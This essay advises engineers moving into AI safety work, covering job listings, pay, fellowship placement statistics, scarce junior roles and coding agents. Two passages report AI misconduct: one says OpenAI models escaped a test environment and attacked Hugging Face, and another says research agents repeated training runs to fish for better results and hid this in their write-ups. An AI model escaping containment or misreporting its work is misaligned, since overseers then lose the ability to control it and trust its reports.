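An engineer who wants to move into safety has a better chance on a team that already works with safety staff. For instance, Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to build its evaluation platform, which measures models' capabilities and safety and influences training decisions. The engineer would work closely with the safety teams, though the work also helps make models more capable. Before accepting a job like this, an engineer should ask how many people have moved from the team into safety in the past year, and whether a manager can block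 a transfer.

### What the companies advertise

Projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role include training models to undermine the company's own safety techniques, to test how well the techniques hold up. Anthropic wants applicants to have some experience with empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety research, but it doesn't require formal credentials. It conducts all interviews in Python.

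OpenAI explicitly welcomes applicants with no safety experience for its role *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. The work includes turning real incidents involving AI agents into training data and tests. But candidates need a strong feel for current research on frontier models, which most backend engineers don't have. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) has lower formal requirements: three years of software development, machine-learning engineering or research, and some experience working with research teams.

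Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* describes a job that includes monitoring customers who use Claude through its API, automatic enforcement, and dashboards for the analysts who review suspicious cases. Experience with spam or fraud is welcome, and the listed requirements don't include training models. This job is probably the most natural move for an engineer from a payments company. OpenAI's *Fullstack Engineer, Safety Engineering* (2026) shows that the company's safety department hires web engineers too.

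Some security engineers protect model weights from theft, while others restrict what their company's own AI agents can do. OpenAI's role of *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* is an example of the second kind. The company wants a researcher or engineer who can reason rigorously about security boundaries and build and test practical protections.

Work on training systems is harder to classify as safety or capabilities. In July, Anthropic (2026) advertised for a research engineer to take base models through post-training, the later stages of training that turn them into the Claude models people use. Developers make many safety changes to a model during post-training, but they also improve its abilities.

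The table shows advertised US base pay. Equity can add a lot to it.

| Post | Company | Online in | Main experience or skills | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, Alignment Science | Anthropic | January 2026 | Significant engineering, some AI research | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Researcher, Agent Safety | OpenAI | September 2026 | Research or machine-learning engineering, or quantitative research | $380,000–$500,000 |
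| Research engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment | Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Three years in software or machine learning | $174,000–$253,000 |
| Research engineer, Safeguards Labs | Anthropic | April 2026 | Leading research projects independently | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Software engineer, Safeguards | Anthropic | August 2026 | Python and TypeScript; eight years preferred | $320,000–$485,000 |
| Full-stack engineer, Safety Engineering | OpenAI | January 2026 | Full-stack development | $210,000–$325,000 |

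Pay can change quickly. By March, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) listed pay of $350,000 to $500,000. Google DeepMind's range for research engineers is much lower than the others, even with its 15% target bonus. METR's base salaries are close to Anthropic's, but it has no shares to offer.

Anthropic sponsors visas for many roles, though not for every candidate, and expects staff to be in the office at least a quarter of the time. OpenAI's agent-safety researchers work from its San Francisco office three days a week.

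### How much demand there is for security skills

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the AI-company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information-security skills. The figure comes from Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which analysed the board's AI safety and security posts from March 2023 to March 2026. Of the 645 posts at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, 314 (48.7%) had the information-security tag, compared with 12% of posts at all other organisations on the board. The next most common tags at the six companies were software engineering (39.2%) and research (37.1%).

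Anthropic accounts for 253 of the 645 posts, but it doesn't distort the result, because security made up 45.5% of its own posts. The choice of posts is a bigger problem, because 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good, so the figure doesn't describe everything the companies hire for. In 2024, after losing confidence in OpenAI, it limited its listings there to security and direct safety work, which probably raised the security share. The number of posts can also differ from the number of hires, since a company may advertise one vacancy twice or fill several from one post.

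Only 52 of the 314 posts tagged "security", about one in six, were also tagged "research". MATS, by contrast, bases half of its score for Empirical applicants on research skills. A security specialist with no publications may therefore find it easier to get a job at an AI company than a place in a research fellowship.

Few programmes prepare people for this work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that starting more would be valuable, but cautions that future demand is hard to predict because AI models are themselves getting better at cybersecurity.

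### Whether the work reduces risk

80,000 Hours thinks that safety, security and some governance jobs at AI companies are among the most useful jobs anywhere for people suited to them. It discloses an indirect connection to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

A forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues instead that people concerned about safety shouldn't support companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that OpenAI's push to build larger models led Google and others to compete, and that Anthropic was going the same way. It also criticises 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at these companies without warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour.

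The best argument for working inside an AI company is access. Staff can use stronger models, more computing power and better experimental tools than outsiders can, and they work alongside the people who train the models. This argument is still strong for implementation work, but it has become weaker for evaluation work because companies have begun to give outside evaluators access.

The companies also have most of the money and computing power, but their leadership decides how much a safety team gets. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. Anyone considering a job on a safety team would benefit from asking how much computing power it actually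 used last quarter.

Staff may also influence what their company does. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. 80,000 Hours thinks this prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* also credits current OpenAI employees with getting the company to clarify its political activities and make commitments about them.

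These examples are encouraging, but in neither did staff stop or delay a release. Two other OpenAI examples on the same page are people who used their experience elsewhere. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours itself says that changing a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a main reason for taking a job there.

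The main argument against these jobs is that the work speeds up AI development and leaves less time to make it safe. Even alignment research can do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours replies that much alignment research probably still reduces risk overall, and that slowing down now might only lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, once more computing power is available.

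How much a job speeds up AI development depends heavily on the work involved. 80,000 Hours thinks that protecting powerful models from theft is probably good however responsible the company is, which makes security the easiest of these jobs to justify. It also suggests in its guide that post-training contributes less to acceleration than building larger models. This was reasonable in August 2024, but the view is no longer reliable because companies have since made a lot of progress through reinforcement learning during post-training.

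80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that turning down a harmful job makes no difference because someone else will do it anyway. The company presumably chose the applicant because it expected them to do the work better than the next candidate, and its high salaries suggest that good people are hard to find. The same reasoning also makes a good hire on a safety team more valuable.

Safety staff can also make their employer more credible to regulators, customers and new recruits. This is a bigger concern for a famous researcher than for an unknown engineer. A researcher who leaves can publicly withdraw that support, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI's Superalignment team and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Until May 2024, however, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

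### OpenAI's disbanded teams

A company can also dissolve the team that an engineer joined. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) lists three cases at OpenAI:

- Superalignment ended in May 2024, less than a year after OpenAI announced it, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left.
- AGI Readiness ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left.
- Mission Alignment ended in February 2026, after 16 months.

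In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. When the journalists asked to talk to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Google DeepMind, by contrast, states in its advertisement that its safety team's purpose is to reduce existential and catastrophic risk.

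OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July, when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). This could make safety measures easier to implement, because the person responsible for safety also has authority over research, but that person also has to choose between safety and research when they conflict.

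In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The change reportedly came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both sides agree that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

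Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI replies that the leaders of this work all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. That partly answers the concern, because someone is still responsible for the whole. It is less reassuring for an engineer who wants to spend several years on one problem, since a new manager can change a team's priorities without firing anyone.

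These changes all happened at OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about how stable safety teams are at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

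## What becomes of participants

Fellowship programmes publish encouraging figures, mostly on their recruitment pages, for how many fellows went on to safety jobs. These averages mix engineers from other fields with doctoral students and people who already had safety experience, so the engineers' chances could be quite different.

### The MATS placement rate

In November 2026 MATS reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni worked in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in the year it had said 80%. That looks like a decline, but MATS had also changed whom it counted:

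| Date | Share in the field | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 78% | 72 people from the first four programmes who answered a survey |
| January 2026 | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 |
| Mid-2026 | 80% | "Alumni", with no cut-off date |
| November 2026 | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 |

The January cut-off comes from Dhan, a member of MATS's staff, who announced the summer 2026 applications. The November figure adds everyone who graduated in 2025. Suppose those people make up a third of the larger group, and 80% is still right for the rest. Their own rate, x, then follows from

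⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × x = 75%

which gives x = 65%. It would be normal for recent graduates to be that far behind. Most fellows stay for an extension, and some take a much longer route. Johannes Treutlein, for example, took part in summer 2022, started a doctorate and joined Anthropic in 2024. When MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension, it found no clear case of a fellow reaching the frontier-company job they had planned on, although most had aimed for one.

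A harder job market could produce the same gap, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. A new definition is less likely to be the cause, because MATS's mid-2026 home page described the work in the same words as the November page and still gave the figure as 80%.

Mentions of the figure also tend to obscure its pre-2025 cut-off. A MATS forum post for the same application round gave it as about 80% of alumni, next to a total of 446 fellows, and the mid-2026 home page put it next to a total of 527. Readers could easily conclude that more than 400 alumni worked in safety, which the figure doesn't show.

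Some participants work in the field without having a job in it. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29% were doing research independently. One respondent reported working on making models more capable, as did two more who replied late. If the current 75% also includes independent researchers, the share with a salaried job is lower.

The 72 replies were 46% of those eligible, so about 85 people didn't reply. The true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each alumnus worked, since this is usually public. If the 75% comes from that search, it is better evidence than the survey, but MATS doesn't say how it got the number.

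### Anthropic's falling percentages

The figures for Anthropic's fellowship have fallen too. An early Anthropic advertisement described the first cohort, which had 10 to 15 people according to Rumage's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). A January 2026 Anthropic posting used similar percentages for something slightly different, and Anthropic's current page covers a much larger programme.

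| Published | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on the first cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined full-time |
| January 2026, on previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| June 2026, on previous cohorts | – | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026, on more than 200 fellows (jobs: past cohorts only) | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined to work full-time on AI safety |

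The first cohort was too small to show much. If Anthropic hired five of 12 fellows, the rate was 42%, and one hire fewer would have made it 33%. The 95% interval for five out of 12 runs from about 19% to 68%. The later rate of 35% is well within that range, so there is no good evidence that a fellow's chances of a job have fallen. The number of jobs has certainly grown. "Over 40%" of the first cohort was about six people, whereas 35% of, say, 150 past fellows would be more than 50.

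Recent fellows' lack of time to publish could easily explain the lower publication rate. If 80% of fellows eventually publish, but 38 of the 200 have only just started or finished, then about 130 of the other 162 would have published, or 65% of all fellows.

Anthropic also changed its wording, which makes the comparison less reliable. A fellow can write a paper that is never published, or publish a tool such as Petri instead of a paper. The newer hiring figure is narrower because it covers only people who joined to work on safety. It leaves out fellows who joined a team that makes Claude more capable, whom the older figure may have included.

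Offers also differ from hires, since people can turn an offer down. The hiring rate is the better figure for comparing the fellowship with a job elsewhere. It is high partly because the four-month fellowship also serves as a job interview. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in working there, and some of them might have got a job by applying directly.

### What MATS alumni credit

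MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It asked what about the programme had helped them:

| Benefit | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common answer in the table, but the written summary says that connections and CVs dominate the list and that alumni named skills less often. The summary is right only if CVs, connections and references count as one category, which totals 75 answers, though not necessarily from 75 people.

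Skill makes someone better at the work, while a CV line mostly helps them get chosen over other candidates. For an engineer with no contacts in the field, a mentor's reference may be worth more than another month of technical practice. The reference does less than the practice would for the field as a whole, although employers save time when a programme has already tested the candidates.

The survey's employment figures are unusable. Across the 106 replies that MATS broke down by cohort, 95% of respondents are listed as working at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies. That includes all 18 people from the extension of the summer 2025 cohort, who were still fellows or had only just finished. Perhaps they gave their mentors' employers, or MATS miscoded the answers. The summary gives 50–80% or more at safety organisations, which is more believable but doesn't match the table.

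The publication figures are more plausible. Of the 73 respondents from cohorts 4 to 7, 77% had published something, compared with 36% of the 33 from cohort 8. One would expect this gap if recent fellows hadn't had time to publish.

Any placement rate from this survey would be an upper limit in practice, because answering was voluntary and people with good news are more likely to answer. In an invented example, 240 of 400 alumni work in the field, a true rate of 60%. If 35% of those 240 and 15% of the other 160 reply, the survey gets 84 replies from people in the field and 24 from people outside it, for an apparent rate of 78%. MATS warns against treating the survey as unbiased and recommends using it as an upper bound.

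### What ARENA can take credit for

Even a placement rate that covers every participant doesn't measure what a programme achieved, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (its counterfactual effect).

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants (23%) had full-time safety jobs starting within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, so none of these jobs can count as an effect of it. Applicants to any programme would do well to ask how many of the graduates counted in its placement rate already had job offers when they arrived.

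Another six participants were going through hiring processes, two of which ARENA reports resulted directly from the participants being at the course and its office. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had a job yet, and either might have found a different one without the course. Still, these are the best evidence that the course affected anyone's job prospects.

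The course may have helped in other ways. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 changed their career goals at least partly. An engineer who was about to resign would also benefit from finding out in five weeks that the field is a poor fit.

Programmes can also get people into the field sooner, which Kidd describes as the main goal of MATS. If 100 fellows each start six months earlier, the field gains 50 person-years of work, even if all of them would have entered it eventually. A placement rate measured two years later would not show that gain.

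All this assumes that the job would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone worse. If an equally good candidate would have taken it, the programme has changed who does the work but not how much gets done. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, notes that finding this out requires asking employers, and that none of the programmes she examined had published anything on it.

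In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because MATS didn't report the two answers separately, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. On timing, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Some of these people may also be among the 78%.

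In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is a reasonable argument, and some reason to doubt the programme's effect, though someone might also work unpaid for three months because the mentor was exceptional and hard to work with any other way. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

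Marius Hobbhahn's testimony is stronger. He said that Apollo Research, which he runs, would not exist without MATS, because the founders got to know one another's work there. He is well placed to judge, but one organisation is weak evidence of what happens to the typical fellow.

### Following the people who just missed

A better test would compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely didn't. Thomas-Walters proposes this as a regression discontinuity design, a standard method for studying what happens on either side of a cut-off. A programme would:

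1. Choose the outcome in advance, such as full-time safety work 18 months after the admission decision.
2. List the applicants just above and just below the line.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which group they were in look up their jobs on LinkedIn and their publications.
4. Compare the two groups.

The comparison is fair if the ranking of applicants near the admission cutoff is mostly luck, and some evidence suggests it is. In one retrospective, a senior researcher compared early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

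The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose 50% of the people just below the line and 70% of those just above it have safety jobs after 18 months. For an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.20² ≈ 90.2

or 91 people, 182 in total. If one person in five proves impossible to trace, the study has to start with 114 in each group. Smaller effects need far more people. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, each group would need about 385.

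If 25 applicants on each side of the admissions cutoff were close enough to compare in each cohort, a programme the size of MATS would need four cohorts. ARENA, with perhaps eight on each side, would need 12, so small programmes would have to pool their data. These are minimums, because a full regression discontinuity analysis also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score on each side, which takes a larger sample.

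A cruder option is to compare people who received MATS offers with those on its waiting list. For summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on the waiting list and made about twice as many offers. With the same invented employment rates, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 21 percentage points. But the people with offers include the strongest applicants, so the result would probably overstate what MATS did for them.

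MATS also has no single admissions cutoff, because mentors rank applicants to their own streams. The fairest comparison would be between the last people admitted to each stream and the first people on its waiting list.

Some rejected applicants join another fellowship, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before. The study would therefore compare MATS with an applicant's next-best option. That is useful to applicants, but it would underestimate the benefit of having fellowships at all, which a funder may want to know.

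### Nobody has published the study

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship, and found no published comparison group for any of them. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no impact report. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define these roles or give the number of graduates.

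According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact. These may be better than the published work, but because Coefficient Giving hasn't released them, outsiders can't tell whether they included rejected applicants. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, which reports a response rate and uses outcome measures it had chosen before the survey. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

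Kidd objects to admitting fellows by lottery. He argues that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and that a worse cohort would be a serious loss if AI is only a few years from human level. This is a serious objection to a randomised trial, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which would change nobody's admission and could use records that programmes already have. The programmes would need to settle whether they may use those records for research, since applicants supplied them for a different purpose.

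A commenter who had worked with ML4Good argued that a programme may admit 15 people mainly for the sake of the best three, and that nobody who narrowly misses admission resembles those three. When another commenter made a similar point about exceptional applicants, Thomas-Walters replied that they are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side has data to show who is right. A study comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line could show whether ten more places would be worth paying for, but it couldn't measure what the programme does for its strongest fellows.

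## Why junior places are scarce

Technical AI safety already has far more people looking for junior jobs than it can employ, and ten more fellowship places would produce ten more job seekers. Junior places are scarce partly because newcomers need guidance from experienced researchers, who have little time to give it. Coding agents also do a growing share of the work that beginners used to learn from.

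### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. According to MATS Research, technical organisations lack people who can supervise others, even when they have the money to hire. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, and an organisation that grows too quickly overloads its senior people.

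Organisations hire people who need very little supervision. They want someone who can set a research agenda and contribute almost at once. An engineer who would be excellent after a year of guidance may lose the job to a less talented candidate who needs none.

A bad hire also does more harm when supervision is scarce, because they take up supervisors' time that a better hire could have had. Employers therefore rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor who has supervised 20 fellows and would put a candidate in the top three gives an employer a useful comparison. Praise from a manager at a bank, whom nobody in the field knows, is much harder to interpret.

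MATS has an interest in this conclusion because it offers a long period of observation by a known mentor. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that BlueDot's research also found a need for more senior researchers. Internal headcount limits also stopped some larger organisations from taking on more people, even though they had enough senior staff to do so.

### Fellows and vacancies

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to graduate in 2026, and the number could have been higher because many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for.

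AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), the best available count of vacancies, found 69 open roles in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while about 32 (46%) had explicitly senior titles such as director, principal or chief of staff. Most of the rest did not indicate seniority. Only 11 roles stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

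A role counted as open to beginners if its title included a word like "intern", "junior" or "fellow", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience. This definition can overcount by including fellowships, which are not permanent jobs, and it misses any role that a talented beginner could get but whose advertisement doesn't mention experience.

It would be wrong to divide 2,000 fellows by four jobs and conclude that 500 people compete for each one. The fellows finish over a whole year, while the jobs were open on one day at a small share of the field's employers. If each vacancy stays open for three months, four at a time means 16 a year. Stephen McAleese's list has 68 active technical organisations, and if they all hired at the same rate, there would be

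16 × 68 / 8 = 136 junior jobs a year

or one for every 15 to 18 fellows. This is only a rough guess. Organisations with a public hiring feed are probably larger than average, in which case 136 is too high.

The count also leaves out some important employers:

- It excludes AI companies from the total. Anthropic's own job board had a nearly identical share of early-career roles, though most of those weren't safety jobs.
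- It doesn't cover organisations whose vacancies a program can't read.
- It can't include jobs that nobody advertises.

AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that unadvertised jobs make beginners' prospects worse than they look, because many of these jobs are senior or go to people with connections. This is probably right for complete outsiders, but fellows are better placed because their mentors know them. Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows for safety work, and some of those jobs may never have been advertised as junior vacancies.

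The number of fellows is also an imperfect measure of people looking for work. Someone who completes SPAR and then MATS in the same year may count twice, and some fellows return to a doctorate or already have a job.

### How the queue grows

Even if the number of fellows and the number of jobs both stay the same, competition can get worse each year. In an invented example, the field has 200 senior researchers. Each can guide three juniors at a time, and each junior needs guidance for 18 months. The number of new juniors the field can take is then

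200 × 3 / 1.5 = 400 a year

Suppose that 2,250 people finish fellowships every year and half of them look for a safety job straight away. Of those who don't find one, a third give up and the rest try again the next year:

| Year | Looking for a job | Hired | Still without one | Chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,125 | 400 | 725 | 36% |
| 2 | 1,608 | 400 | 1,208 | 25% |
| 3 | 1,930 | 400 | 1,530 | 21% |

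The queue stops growing only when the number of people who give up each year equals the number of new people who can't find a place. By then 2,575 people are looking, and about 16% of them get a job each year. Many will take a second or third fellowship while they wait. Employers can then ask for more experience, which makes it harder for someone applying for the first time.

The figure of 400 is a high estimate. If McAleese's growth rate of 21% still holds, a technical field of about 750 people adds roughly 160 posts a year, including senior ones. Departures would create some more.

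More money would change the result in this example only if it paid for more supervision. The field could take more juniors if it had more senior researchers, if each could guide more people, or if juniors needed guidance for less time. It would take fewer if senior researchers gave junior work to AI agents.

### Why agents help senior engineers more

Some teams at frontier AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. His interviewees thought agents were more useful to senior engineers, who catch the bad designs that juniors tend to accept.

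An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. An agent writes ten features for a senior engineer and ten for a junior one. Each feature saves two days of work, but three of every ten have a serious design flaw. A flaw takes one day to fix if the engineer notices it immediately, and ten days if other code already depends on it. The senior engineer notices all three flaws and the junior notices one:

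senior: 10 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 17 days saved

junior: 10 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 2 × 10 = −1 day saved

The junior would have been slightly better off without the agent.

Some independent evidence supports the interviewees. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested agents on programs they had to keep changing and found that quality problems accumulated over successive changes. A survey of software companies, described in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), found that agents had made code faster to write but moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The survey is weaker evidence because Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned it.

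The advantage of senior engineers may shrink as agents improve. If only one feature in ten had a flaw and the junior missed it, the junior would save 10 days and the senior 19. Better agents could therefore make a junior engineer much more useful, or unnecessary if a senior engineer could run more agents instead. Teichman's interviewees expected something closer to the second outcome, with less demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

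### What agents can do at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is close to a description of a junior research job.

More recent estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human help:

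| Type of task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that serves models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of clearly specified tasks and 6% of vague ones. If researchers assign equal numbers of both, its success rate is 23%. If they learn to assign only the clear ones, the rate rises to 40% even though the agent hasn't improved. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which hides some of the improvement. According to the September report, researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so easier assignments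 probably don't fully explain the rise in success.

It also matters to engineers that agents do much worse at serving models than at monitoring training runs. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of over 60 tasks in AI research, monitoring means watching a training run, catching problems as they appear and getting the run working properly again. Much of this is repetitive, and the graphs often show when something is wrong. Serving code has to stay fast and reliable while many people use the model. Agents may do worse at it because a change can pass every test and still fail under real traffic.

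In the six months before the September report, more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI. But engineers already help one another less in some ordinary ways. Several teams held regular sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting, though the evidence is anecdotal.

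OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the answers don't show which people would go. Agents are also not obviously cheaper than juniors. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is well above the starting salary for many safety jobs, although OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models.

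The use of agents hasn't reduced the amount of safety work either. OpenAI's measure of the effort its researchers put into safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and existing staff who moved into safety. The measure doesn't show how many of the new hires were juniors.

### A whole research project is harder

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much larger job that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave to agents. They had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model, and the researchers compared the result with a method that people had recently published but that the agents hadn't seen. Each agent had a strong starting method and 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access, and had to do everything from choosing an idea to analysing the results.

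On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. This fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the method's much slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance differences between them. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its repeats at all in its own.

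Reporting only the best of several runs can easily make a useless method seem to work. If its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A good reviewer would ask how many runs there were, look at all the scores and run the method again with new random seeds.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the published method from their training data but still couldn't match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck. That is encouraging for engineers, though the test covers only one invention and the models have since improved. Epoch AI also tried Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work, and neither met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra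 at real work?*.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. An agent can finish nearly half of the short tasks a researcher gives it and still fail at a project where it has to choose the tasks and judge its own progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify from research in general. Junior jobs involve a lot of narrow, easily verified work, so they are vulnerable even though agents can't yet replace a research team.

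### Which engineering skills lose value

Some engineering skills are worth much less than they were in 2021: writing code quickly from a clear specification, porting a known method from one library to another, setting up a standard experiment, and finding routine infrastructure faults. Watching a training run for familiar problems is also losing value quickly, if OpenAI's 79% figure is roughly right.

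Being able to check work is more valuable when agents do the work. An engineer who can read unfamiliar code, find a hidden assumption and design a test for it can make good use of several agents at once. Statistics also matters, because an agent that keeps trying analyses until one gives a good result can produce a false finding faster than a person can. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about "AI slop" and agents' judgment in research.

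Engineers who can turn a vague aim into a sequence of clear tasks have also become more useful, because agents do best with clear tasks. So have those who understand large production systems. MATS Research lists several skills that safety organisations have trouble finding:

- navigating a large codebase and quickly understanding its existing infrastructure;
- coordinating work across teams;
- knowing when quick, disposable code is enough and when the code has to last.

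An engineer with ten years in industry may well have all three, while a recent graduate who has only written code in notebooks probably has none.

It is less clear how long research taste will protect anyone. OpenAI's researchers examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said agents had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. METR's latest tests don't settle the question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

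AI agents may make the shortage of supervisors worse in the long run. People usually learn to judge code by writing it, breaking it and having someone explain what went wrong. If agents do all the simple tasks, an organisation saves time now but trains fewer people who could supervise others in five years. Each employer has good reason to hire people already trained elsewhere, so the field may train too few.

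### More supervisors, managers and founders

The most direct remedy is to train or recruit more senior researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, new programmes would still be valuable if they aimed at more senior people or at roles that employers can't fill. In the invented example above, each additional supervisor would create two junior places a year.

Research judgment takes years to develop, and people who teach it have less time for their own research. Recruiting experienced people from other fields is quicker in principle, but some of them describe long hiring processes and employers who don't know how to interpret their experience. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

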